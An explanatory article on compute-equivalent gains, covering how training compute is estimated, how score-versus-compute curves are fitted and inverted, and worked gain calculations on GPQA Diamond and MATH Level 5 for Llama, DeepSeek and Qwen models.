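# Compute-equivalent gains estimated benchmark by benchmark

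## What a compute-equivalent gain on one benchmark means

A compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement in artificial intelligence by the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Suppose a laboratory finds a better way to train its models, and its next model scores higher on a benchmark than an older model trained with the same amount of computation. If the old method would have needed five times as much computation to reach the higher score, the gain on that benchmark is 5.

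The measure is useful because developers spend more on training while also getting more out of each unit of spending, through better algorithms and data. Forecasters care how fast this second kind of progress is. According to an essay in Gradient Updates, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, if the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, leading developers reach new capabilities sooner and rivals with smaller budgets can follow soon after.

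### Training compute and how outsiders estimate it

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large set of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often leave this figure out of their papers, so others have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes two main methods.

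One way to estimate training compute is to count operations. A language model uses about two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or a fragment of a word), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so the formula counts only their active parameters.

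The other method is to multiply the chips' running time by their peak speed and by the share of that peak they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 for its image model iGPT-L. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Methods of estimating training compute can give different results even for a well-documented model. For Llama 3-70B, counting operations gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10²⁴, and Epoch AI took the geometric mean. Its 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 either way for its most confident estimates, 10 for the middling ones and about 31 for the speculative ones, which include GPT-4. A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio of two compute figures, so an error in either changes the gain by the same factor.

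Training runs differ in compute by many powers of ten, so researchers usually plot scores against the base-10 logarithm of compute, or log compute. One unit on that scale is called a decade and is a tenfold increase in compute.

### Scores, and why they rise with compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, has multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, and guessing scores about 25%. In the results accompanying Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 25%, 45% and 51% on it.

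Those three models form a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained with nearly the same method and data. Most things except scale stay fixed within a family, so the scores show the effect of additional compute. More compute allows more parameters and more training text, and the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that prediction error improves smoothly and predictably, while gains on downstream tasks are less regular. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat guessing, and that above this level scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Because scores start near chance and cannot exceed 100%, the full curve is roughly S-shaped.

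Different model families follow different curves of capability against training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted data from about 100 public models and found them consistent with families varying only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. A compute-equivalent gain measures such a difference in efficiency.

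### The definition

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing improvements. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that a five-point gain from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. Game scores have the same problem. In StarPilot, a shooting game for testing AI agents, reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, and reaching 15 or 20 takes little more. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton and colleagues measured performance in compute instead. They defined an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute with which any model in a reference family reaches the same result.

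The compute-equivalent gain applies that idea to a comparison between methods. For a benchmark $b$, write $S^{\text{old}}_b(C)$ for the score of the old method at training compute $C$, and $S^{\text{new}}_b(C)$ for the score of the new one. The gain is the factor $m_b$ that satisfies

$$S^{\text{old}}_b(m_b \times C) = S^{\text{new}}_b(C).$$

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) turned this into a procedure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The procedure is to measure a model's score at compute $C$ with and without the improvement, estimate the compute $C'$ at which the unimproved method would match the higher score, and divide $C'$ by $C$. They add that the unimproved model should make the best possible use of its compute. If its developer had chosen the wrong balance of parameters and data, part of the apparent gain would come from correcting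 that mistake.

The third step is the difficult one, because usually nobody has trained the hypothetical larger model. Davidson and colleagues often estimated only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times the training compute, so the gain from the tools on those tests is more than 20.

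One improvement can have two compute-equivalent gains, as in this invented example. A developer trains model A with an old method and model B with a new one, each on 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer also has two larger versions of A, and all four models are tested on algebra and law.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Algebra | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old method) | 10²⁴ | 30% | 60% |
| Larger sibling of A | 3 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 65% |
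| Largest sibling of A | 10²⁵ | 50% | 70% |
| B (new method) | 10²⁴ | 40% | 70% |

B beats A by ten points on both tests. To match B, the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in algebra, a gain of 3, and 10²⁵ FLOP in law, a gain of 10. The geometric mean of these gains, about 5.5, is too high for algebra and too low for law.

The law gain is also the less certain of the two. Law scores rise only ten points per decade of compute, so a small error in B's score greatly changes the estimated compute needed to match it. Real benchmarks have this problem too. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 3 points for Llama 3.1-405B on GPQA Diamond, and at 12 points per decade, an error of that size changes a gain by a factor of about 1.8.

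### Hernandez and Brown's measurement

The idea of a compute-equivalent gain predates the term. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took it from classical computer science, where researchers judge an algorithm by how much work it needs to solve a fixed problem. Their fixed problem was to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in the field. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a model had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images.

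"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compares how many training operations later image models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, using mostly public re-implementations. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the data at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or about 44 times fewer operations in total.

VGG-11 is newer than AlexNet but used about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so its gain at that target is below 1. It ends up more accurate than AlexNet if training continues. The figure of 44 also depends on choices about training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping it there would have cut the factor to 30. Smoothing the newer models' learning-rate schedules often raised their measured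 efficiency by two to four times.

Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute a new method needs to match the old model's score, while Davidson and colleagues estimate how much the old method would need to match the new model's score. The two factors agree only if the gap between the old and new curves, in log compute, is the same at both scores. Hernandez and Brown's version is more practical because every model in it exists. They note that scaling up an old method may give absurd numbers. For example, DQN, an early game-playing system, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go at AlphaGo's level. In such cases they recommend looking at the whole curve. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly cautions that when a language model's gain is very large, the implied training run may be impossible because there is not enough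 text for it.

Hernandez and Brown also defined effective compute. For the models of 2018, it is the compute needed to match them by scaling up the models of 2012 with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". It equals actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen reference. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image models became 25 times as efficient, so Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, since it applies an efficiency factor from one image test to the largest systems in every field.

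Economists still multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models capability as a function of this product, with the qualification that the product is enough only if algorithmic progress is scale-free, meaning that the gain is the same at every level of compute. In the invented example, B's effective compute relative to the old method is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in algebra and 10²⁵ FLOP in law, so an effective compute figure should come with both the benchmark and the reference method.

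### One-off gains and yearly rates

A gain between two particular models is a plain factor, with no time in it. A claim that algorithms improve "3× a year" is a rate, and it describes how the compute needed for a given score falls as newer methods come out. To turn a one-off gain $m$ into a rate, divide it over the $t$ years between the two releases:

$$r = m^{1/t}.$$

A gain of 10 between models released 18 months apart works out at about 4.6× a year. Many researchers prefer to quote the halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half:

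$$h = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln r}.$$

A rate of 3× a year is equivalent to a halving time of about 7.6 months, 4× to 6 months, and 10× to about 3.6 months. Epoch AI has estimated a halving time of 8 months for language models, which is about 2.8× a year. Some papers use orders of magnitude instead. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the same rate as 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, roughly 60× a year, and a halving time of two months.

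Hernandez and Brown speak of the doubling time of efficiency, which is the same thing as the halving time of compute. They found these factors for different tasks:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Factor | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet | EfficientNet | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
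| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown's own table has 6 years in the first row, but the 7 years in their abstract fits a doubling time of 16 months better. The last row shows how a rate can mislead. A fivefold gain in two months would compound to a gain of more than 15,000-fold if it continued for a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results come from single research groups over short periods and belong to a different regime from the image and translation results. Part of the Dota saving also arose because the game's designers kept changing the game during the original training run.

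### Why calculate it for each benchmark

Reporting a single multiplier for a new method implies that $m_b$ is the same for every $b$. That could be true if the method makes learning more efficient in general, because it then acts like extra compute, which helps on a wide range of tasks. But a developer can also improve a model on only some tasks, for instance by giving it a calculator or adding mathematics to its training data. Davidson and colleagues say that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. The extreme case in their survey is InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, which had a gain above 3,900 on that task and none on many standard language tests.

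Hernandez and Brown suspected that heavily researched tasks would show similar rates, but thought some reasoning tasks might show only small gains from the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that their approach is sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. The second row of their table is some evidence against this, since a much higher accuracy target gave almost the same doubling time. But that row tests only a second threshold on the same benchmark, and the doubling time for translation was 6 months, compared with 16 months for image classification.

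Estimating the factor $m_b$ separately for each benchmark $b$ lets it differ between benchmarks, but the estimates are noisier because each uses fewer scores. Researchers have estimated $m_b$ by fitting sigmoid curves to scores as a function of log compute, measuring the horizontal shift between curves, tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score, regressing scores on compute and release date, and fitting one scaling law to many model families at once.

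## Fitting a benchmark's score against training compute

Measuring a gain requires the old method's score at amounts of compute that nobody tried. Researchers usually estimate that score by fitting a curve, called the reference curve, through existing models. They choose the models, assign each a compute figure, pick a functional form (the type of equation), fit it, and check its predictions for models left out of the fit.

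### Models, compute figures and fitting

The cleanest data come from a scaling ladder, a series of models that one team trains with the same recipe at larger and larger scales. The team knows the compute of every run. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) describes a ladder built at Apple, with 48 compute budgets and models of up to 17 billion parameters. But ladders are small. Apple's largest runs used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

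Published models reach much higher levels of training compute, and many already have scores on a public leaderboard. But their compute figures are estimates, and an error of a factor of 3 moves a point about half an order of magnitude along the horizontal axis. Ordinary curve fitting treats compute as exact and attributes all the misfit to the scores, so it understates the uncertainty in the curve. Random errors in compute also tend to make the fitted curve flatter than the true one.

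Software fits the curve by searching for the parameter values that bring it closest to the measured scores, usually by minimising the sum of squared gaps. For an S-shaped curve, this search can stop at a poor solution, so it is worth running from several starting points. Researchers tend to drop the weakest models. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five percentage points above guessing, because lower scores varied too much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports steadier fits without the lowest-compute points.

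The models held out to check the fit should be the largest ones. Most smooth curves can fill a gap between two known models, but estimating a gain often requires extending the reference curve beyond the largest model in the family. Krajewski and colleagues fitted runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used the fit to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger.

### The sigmoid and its parameters

The most common functional form is a sigmoid. Write $x$ for log compute and $s$ for the score as a fraction between 0 and 1. Then

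$$s = g + (c-g)\,\sigma\big(\beta(x-x_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The floor $g$ is the score from random guessing, and the ceiling $c$ is the score that no amount of compute will exceed. The midpoint $x_0$ is the log compute at which the score is halfway between them. The steepness $\beta$ sets how fast the score rises: the slope is $\beta(c-g)/4$ per decade at the midpoint and lower on both sides.

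Item response theory, which psychologists use to model exams, gives a theoretical reason to expect this shape. In that theory, a test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly is a sigmoid in ability, with a floor for lucky guesses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses this curve with the logarithm of model size in place of ability. It assumes that all the questions in a test are equally hard, so that one curve describes the whole test. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and averaging many sigmoids with different midpoints gives a flatter curve that need not be a sigmoid.

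For multiple-choice questions, the floor should be the guessing rate, or 25% with four options. Krajewski and colleagues instead measured it by training ten tiny models on less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each and averaging their scores. Published models can do worse than guessing. On GPQA Diamond, Yi-1.5-34B scores 6% and Mistral 7B scores 14%, and Epoch AI explains such results by models failing to understand the question format. On the leaderboard that Kearns used, the software takes whichever answer letter the model rates most probable, so a model cannot lose marks by failing to give an answer. For tests with written answers, such as MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics), the floor is close to zero.

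The ceiling falls below 100% when some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores about 95%. Krajewski and colleagues assume a ceiling of 100% in their main equation and offer a variant with a lower ceiling. Until some model comes close to the ceiling, the analyst has to assume a value for it, because the scores give little evidence of where it is.

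### From a score back to compute

To find the compute that corresponds to a score, solve the equation for $x$. Subtracting $g$ and dividing by $c-g$ gives the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling, $p=(s-g)/(c-g)$. Since $p=\sigma(\beta(x-x_0))$, applying the inverse of $\sigma$, which is $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives

$$x = x_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{logit}\!\left(\frac{s-g}{c-g}\right) = x_0+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{s-g}{c-s}.$$

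The formula converts a new model's score into a value of $x$, and subtracting the model's own log compute from $x$ gives the logarithm of its gain. The formula has no solution for a score at or below the floor, or at or above the ceiling.

Any error in the score becomes an error in compute. Differentiating the sigmoid gives

$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \beta\,\frac{(s-g)(c-s)}{c-g},$$

and so a small error $\delta s$ in the score produces an error in log compute of about

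$$\delta x \approx \delta s\,\frac{c-g}{\beta\,(s-g)(c-s)}.$$

The product $(s-g)(c-s)$ is largest halfway between floor and ceiling and shrinks to zero at either end. On a test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95% and $\beta=1$, the curve rises at most 17.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the score is uncertain by 3 points, $\delta x$ is about 0.17 at a score of 60%, which is a factor of 1.5 in compute. At 30% or 90% it is about 0.65, a factor of 4.4.

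### Which curve fits best

Owen (2024) compared functions for predicting benchmark scores from a model's scale. According to Kearns, Owen found that a logistic curve, another name for this sigmoid, was the most accurate and that linear functions did poorly. The data included tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, 23 reasoning and language tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its designers chose them. Owen's equation subtracts the guessing rate from each score, fits a logistic curve to the remainder and adds an offset. That curve always spans 100 points, so it suits multiple-choice tests badly, because a test with a 25% guessing rate has only 75 points available. Kearns's version compresses the curve to fit between the guessing rate and 100%.

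Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sloth* that Owen's best-performing versions use one pair of coefficients for every model family. The result is therefore about predicting a new model's score without knowing who trained it or how. It doesn't establish that a logistic curve also best describes a single family.

Kearns tested the logistic form on many more models, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The share of the variance in scores that the fitted curves explain ranges from 12% on "Web of lies", a logic puzzle, to 52% on "Ruin names", a wordplay task.

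These fits are weak partly because they use the number of parameters. Kearns chose that variable because the leaderboard lists it, but two models of equal size may have trained on very different amounts of text. The 4,395 models are also far from independent. Two other researchers who analysed an earlier version of the leaderboard cut 3,862 entries to 591 to remove redundant models.

In a further test, Kearns fitted each task to the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. On a rescaled score, the mean squared error of the size-only curve rose from 1.70 on the fitted scores to 3.56 on the held-out ones. Predictions based on the same models' results on the other tasks had errors of 1.47 and 1.16, depending on the method. Approaches that summarise a model in a few capability scores build on this link between tasks. Splitting by score is a harsh test for any curve based on size, because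 the held-out models are by construction the ones that did best, including those that did well for reasons other than size.

The Apple ladder allows a cleaner comparison, since every run has a known budget and the same recipe. Krajewski and colleagues proposed a two-parameter equation for the rescaled score $Q=(s-g)/(1-g)$ at training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Plotted against log compute, the simple equation is also S-shaped, but lopsided. It rises fastest when the score is about 37% of the way from floor to ceiling, whereas the sigmoid is steepest at 50%. The simple equation was compared with a "broken" power law, a more flexible equation with six parameters that allows the trend to bend. On the held-out larger runs, the simple equation missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, and the flexible one by 2.5. Each was more accurate on six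 of the benchmarks. Both had their largest errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, where the simple equation missed by 5.6 points and the flexible one by 8.1.

The same question arises for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains further by trying tasks and receiving rewards. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted benchmark scores to the compute spent on this stage, measured in chip-hours. A sigmoid and a straight line, both in log compute, described the data well over the range the experiments covered. Beyond that range they predict very different scores, because the line has no ceiling, so the choice of form matters mainly for gains that fall outside the range of the data.

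### When small models score nothing

Fitting any of these curves requires models on its rising part. On a hard benchmark, most models in a ladder may score at the floor, which shows only that the rise starts at higher compute. Scores on some benchmarks also don't rise smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

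Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than compute. Earlier work found that loss predicts benchmark scores more reliably than compute does, so a plot against compute would probably look at least as irregular. They also show that the pattern depends on the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, moved up and down in one study but rose cleanly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. Fitting software will return a midpoint and a steepness for any of these patterns, so an analyst should look at the data points before using the fitted curve.

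van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of models at the floor. They make the benchmark easier in small steps by giving the model part of a correct solution. The hint level $H$ sets how much help it gets, and $H=0$ is the original test. One method shows the model the opening part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences each word the tested model writes.

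The main test used Delphi, an open ladder of models trained on between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2%. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Scores rise smoothly with the hint level, and hints move the curve to the left, towards smaller models. van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one equation to all models and hint levels together. With $x$ for log compute, it reads

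$$s = \max\big(F,\; g+(c-g)\,\sigma(\beta_1 x+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\big).$$

This is the same sigmoid with hints added, and $F$ is the floor where the score stays until it starts to rise. Raising $H$ by one has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$, so the equation treats a hint as worth the same multiple of compute for every model. Setting $H=0$ gives the fitted score of a larger model on the original benchmark.

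This simple equation fits the measurements well, with an average error of 3.1 to 3.3 points for the two methods that show the solution and 1.7 for the teacher method. The forecasts improve even more. In the table, the ordinary method is a sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints.

| Forecast | Error of the ordinary sigmoid (points) | Error with hints (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP Delphi model, from models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP | 13 | under 3 |
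| AIME score of Qwen2.5-32B, from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models | 88 | 3 |
| Median over all families and benchmarks | 21 | 4.3 |

Qwen2.5-32B scores 12% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The ordinary sigmoid, fitted to two models that score close to zero on it, predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would score nearly 100%.

van Adrichem and colleagues chose cases where the problem is real. They left out combinations of family and benchmark in which every model already scored above zero, and an ordinary fit has a better chance there. The results also depend on having several training runs. With three runs at nearly every Delphi budget, forecasts with the teacher method missed by 3.3 points on average, and with one run each they missed by 10.2. An analyst working with published models normally has one run of each. Hinting also needs a verified solution to every question,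 which the hardest new benchmarks may lack. So far its inventors have used it to forecast scores and to rank models, and nobody has yet shown how much it improves an estimated gain.

### One family or many

Epoch AI's trends for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 pool models from many developers. MATH Level 5 scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, compared with 12 for GPQA Diamond, and scatter much more. Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same estimated training compute, between 7.8 and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but they score 22%, 39% and 58% on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase, the gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to about a hundredfold difference in compute.

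GPQA Diamond has outliers as well. DeepSeek-V2 scores 42% with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4 scores 33% with an estimated twenty times as much. Epoch AI attributes the advantage of newer models at equal compute to algorithmic progress. Its trends omit many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no compute estimates for them. The trends cover models released up to early 2025 and do not include the current frontier.

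Fitting a single model family removes differences in training recipe but leaves very few points. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Llama 3.1 has three. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 25%, the guessing rate, so it doesn't help locate where the curve rises. A sigmoid with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100% passes exactly through the other two scores, 45% and 51%, if $\beta$ is about 0.55 and the midpoint is at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the smallest model is left to test this curve, which predicts a score of 38%, not 25%, at the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for the earlier Llama 3-8B.

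The midpoint also depends on the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, a curve through the same two scores has its midpoint at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times lower. The scores are also noisy, and the six-point difference between the two larger models has a standard error of about four points, based on the deviations Epoch AI reports. Two or three models of one family are enough to estimate a rough local slope but not a full S-curve.

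As Maia Polo and colleagues point out, analyses of a single model family often rest on three to five models. Pooling families gives dozens of points, enough to see whether the scores bend, but the scatter around a pooled curve comes largely from differences between recipes, which are what a gain is meant to capture. A gain over a pooled curve is a gain over the average model in the dataset, and adding or removing a few old models changes it.

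Pooling can also distort the slope. If later models are both larger and better trained, the pooled curve rises more steeply than any one family's curve, because it attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. A curve that is too steep understates the compute-equivalent gains, since each extra point of score appears to require less additional compute.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even when scale, architecture and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) change. On that evidence, one curve relating loss to score could reasonably cover models with different architectures if they were trained on the same data. Models from two developers who use different data may need separate curves, even if their architectures match. Outsiders often know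 a published model's architecture but rarely know its training data.

A compromise is to give all model families' curves the same steepness but let each family have its own position along the compute axis. Maia Polo and colleagues do this in *Sloth*, where a single model is enough to estimate a new family's position. This assumes that every family's score responds to compute in the same way, apart from a constant shift.

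## Measuring a gain as a horizontal shift between curves

On a plot of score against log compute, a new model is a single point. If the point lies to the left of the reference curve, the new model needed less compute than the old method would have needed for the same score. The horizontal distance from the point to the curve is the logarithm of the gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the reference curve $f$ to the scores of models that share the old method.
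2. Take the new model's score $s$ and its log compute $x_{\text{new}}$.
3. Invert the curve to find the log compute $x_{\text{eq}} = f^{-1}(s)$ at which the old method would reach $s$.
4. Divide this equivalent compute by the compute the new model actually used:

$$m = 10^{\,x_{\text{eq}} - x_{\text{new}}}.$$

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho draws a gain as the curve shifting left by the same distance at every score. Ho calls this picture oversimplified because it assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. A single new model gives the distance at only one score.

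### A worked example on GPQA Diamond

The GPQA Diamond results that Epoch AI publishes are enough to calculate a gain by hand. The reference is Llama 3.1, whose 70-billion-parameter model scores 45% with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and whose 405-billion-parameter model scores 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵. The comparison model is DeepSeek-V2, which scores 42% with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it two months before Llama 3.1, so the example compares two developers' methods from about the same time.

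Assume a sigmoid with a floor $g$ of 25% and a ceiling $c$ of 100%. By the inverse formula for the sigmoid, $L(s) = \ln\frac{s-g}{c-s}$ then rises in a straight line with log compute, so the equivalent compute follows by proportion from the two Llama models, which have subscripts 1 and 2:

$$x_{\text{eq}} = x_1 + (x_2 - x_1)\,\frac{L(s)-L(s_1)}{L(s_2)-L(s_1)}.$$

Here $L$ is −1.01 for the smaller Llama model, −0.63 for the larger one and −1.23 for DeepSeek-V2. The log compute of the Llama models is 24.90 and 25.58, so

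$$x_{\text{eq}} = 24.90 + 0.68 \times \frac{-1.23+1.01}{-0.63+1.01} \approx 24.51.$$

That is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by DeepSeek-V2's 1.0 × 10²⁴ gives a gain of 3.2.

The choice of curve matters little in this case. A curve with a 90% ceiling gives a gain of 3.3, and a straight line through the two Llama scores gives 3.6. DeepSeek-V2's score is three points below the smaller Llama model's, so the curve extends only a short way past the data.

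Noise in the scores matters much more. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 2 points for DeepSeek-V2. The gain is 1.7 if the model's true score is 40% and 5.9 if it is 44%.

Errors in the reference scores can distort the gain more because they change the slope. The listed standard deviations are 2.3 points for the smaller Llama model and 3.1 for the larger. Moving each score towards the other by that amount gives 47.3% and 48.0%, and the curve through them is almost flat. It reaches 42% at about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would make DeepSeek-V2 some 200,000 times less efficient than Llama 3.1. Moving the two scores apart by the same amounts gives a gain of 7.0. The results vary this much because the formula divides by the gap between the Llama scores, which is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

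The smaller Llama model used 7.9 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 and scored higher. If Llama's scores rise with compute, a Llama model could have matched DeepSeek-V2 with less compute than that, so the gain is below 7.9. Calculating this bound doesn't require the slope of a curve.

The estimated gain also depends on the choice of reference family. Llama 3, which Meta released three months before Llama 3.1, scores 30% with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and 38% with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A sigmoid through those two scores reaches DeepSeek-V2's score of 42% at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises DeepSeek-V2's gain from about 3 to about 17.

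### The same calculation on MATH Level 5

Epoch AI's MATH Level 5 results omit DeepSeek-V2 but include its successor, DeepSeek-V2.5, which scores 46% with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two larger Llama 3.1 models score 39% and 45%. Answers are written out, so the sigmoid through the Llama scores has a floor of zero. It reaches 46% at 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives DeepSeek-V2.5 a compute-equivalent gain of 27, roughly eight times DeepSeek-V2's gain on GPQA Diamond.

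DeepSeek-V2.5 beat the largest Llama model, so estimating the gain requires extending the reference curve past its last data point. The order of the scores again gives a lower bound, here 21, because the largest Llama model used 21 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2.5 and still scored slightly lower. But DeepSeek-V2.5 leads by only one point, and Epoch AI lists no standard deviations for this benchmark, so even the bound is uncertain. DeepSeek also built V2.5 by merging a chat model with a coding model that had seen another 6 trillion tokens, so part of the difference between 3 and 27 comes from comparing two different models.

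Alibaba's Qwen2-72B allows a fairer comparison because it appears in both sets of results. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Llama 3.1 compute for the same score (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | GPQA Diamond | 42% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | MATH Level 5 | 46% | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 27 |
| Qwen2-72B | GPQA Diamond | 38% | 8.0 × 10²³ | 0.27 |
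| Qwen2-72B | MATH Level 5 | 43% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 |

Compared with Llama 3.1, Qwen2-72B is about four times less efficient on the science questions and nearly eight times more efficient in mathematics. An error in its compute estimate cannot explain this 28-fold difference between the two gains, because both are divided by the same estimate.

Much of the factor of 28 comes from the shallow Llama curves, which rise by about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute on either benchmark. Epoch AI's trends across all developers rise by 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. If we start from the smaller Llama model and use those slopes instead, Qwen2-72B's gains are 0.7 on GPQA Diamond and 4.5 on MATH Level 5, which differ by a factor of less than 7.

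On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2-72B scores below the smaller Llama model, so its gain is under 2.6. On MATH Level 5, it scores between the two Llama models, so its gain is between 2.6 and 12.7. If the scores are right, the two gains differ for any rising curve. The seven-point difference on GPQA Diamond is about twice its standard error, so the gains probably do differ, but how much they differ depends heavily on the slope.

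### Davidson and colleagues on post-training enhancements

The bounds above use the same reasoning as most of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" in 2023. They studied post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a web browser;
- prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step;
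- scaffolding, or programs that organise a model's work into subtasks;
- solution choice, where the model generates many answers and a rule or another model picks one;
- better data for fine-tuning, a short further round of training.

They ran no experiments of their own and took scores from the papers that had introduced each technique.

If a smaller improved model beat a larger unimproved one, they used the comparison to set a lower bound, as they did for Toolformer. If the smaller model fell just short, they used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a rough point estimate. If neither comparison was possible, they fitted a line to the scores of the unimproved models and inverted it, as in the example above.

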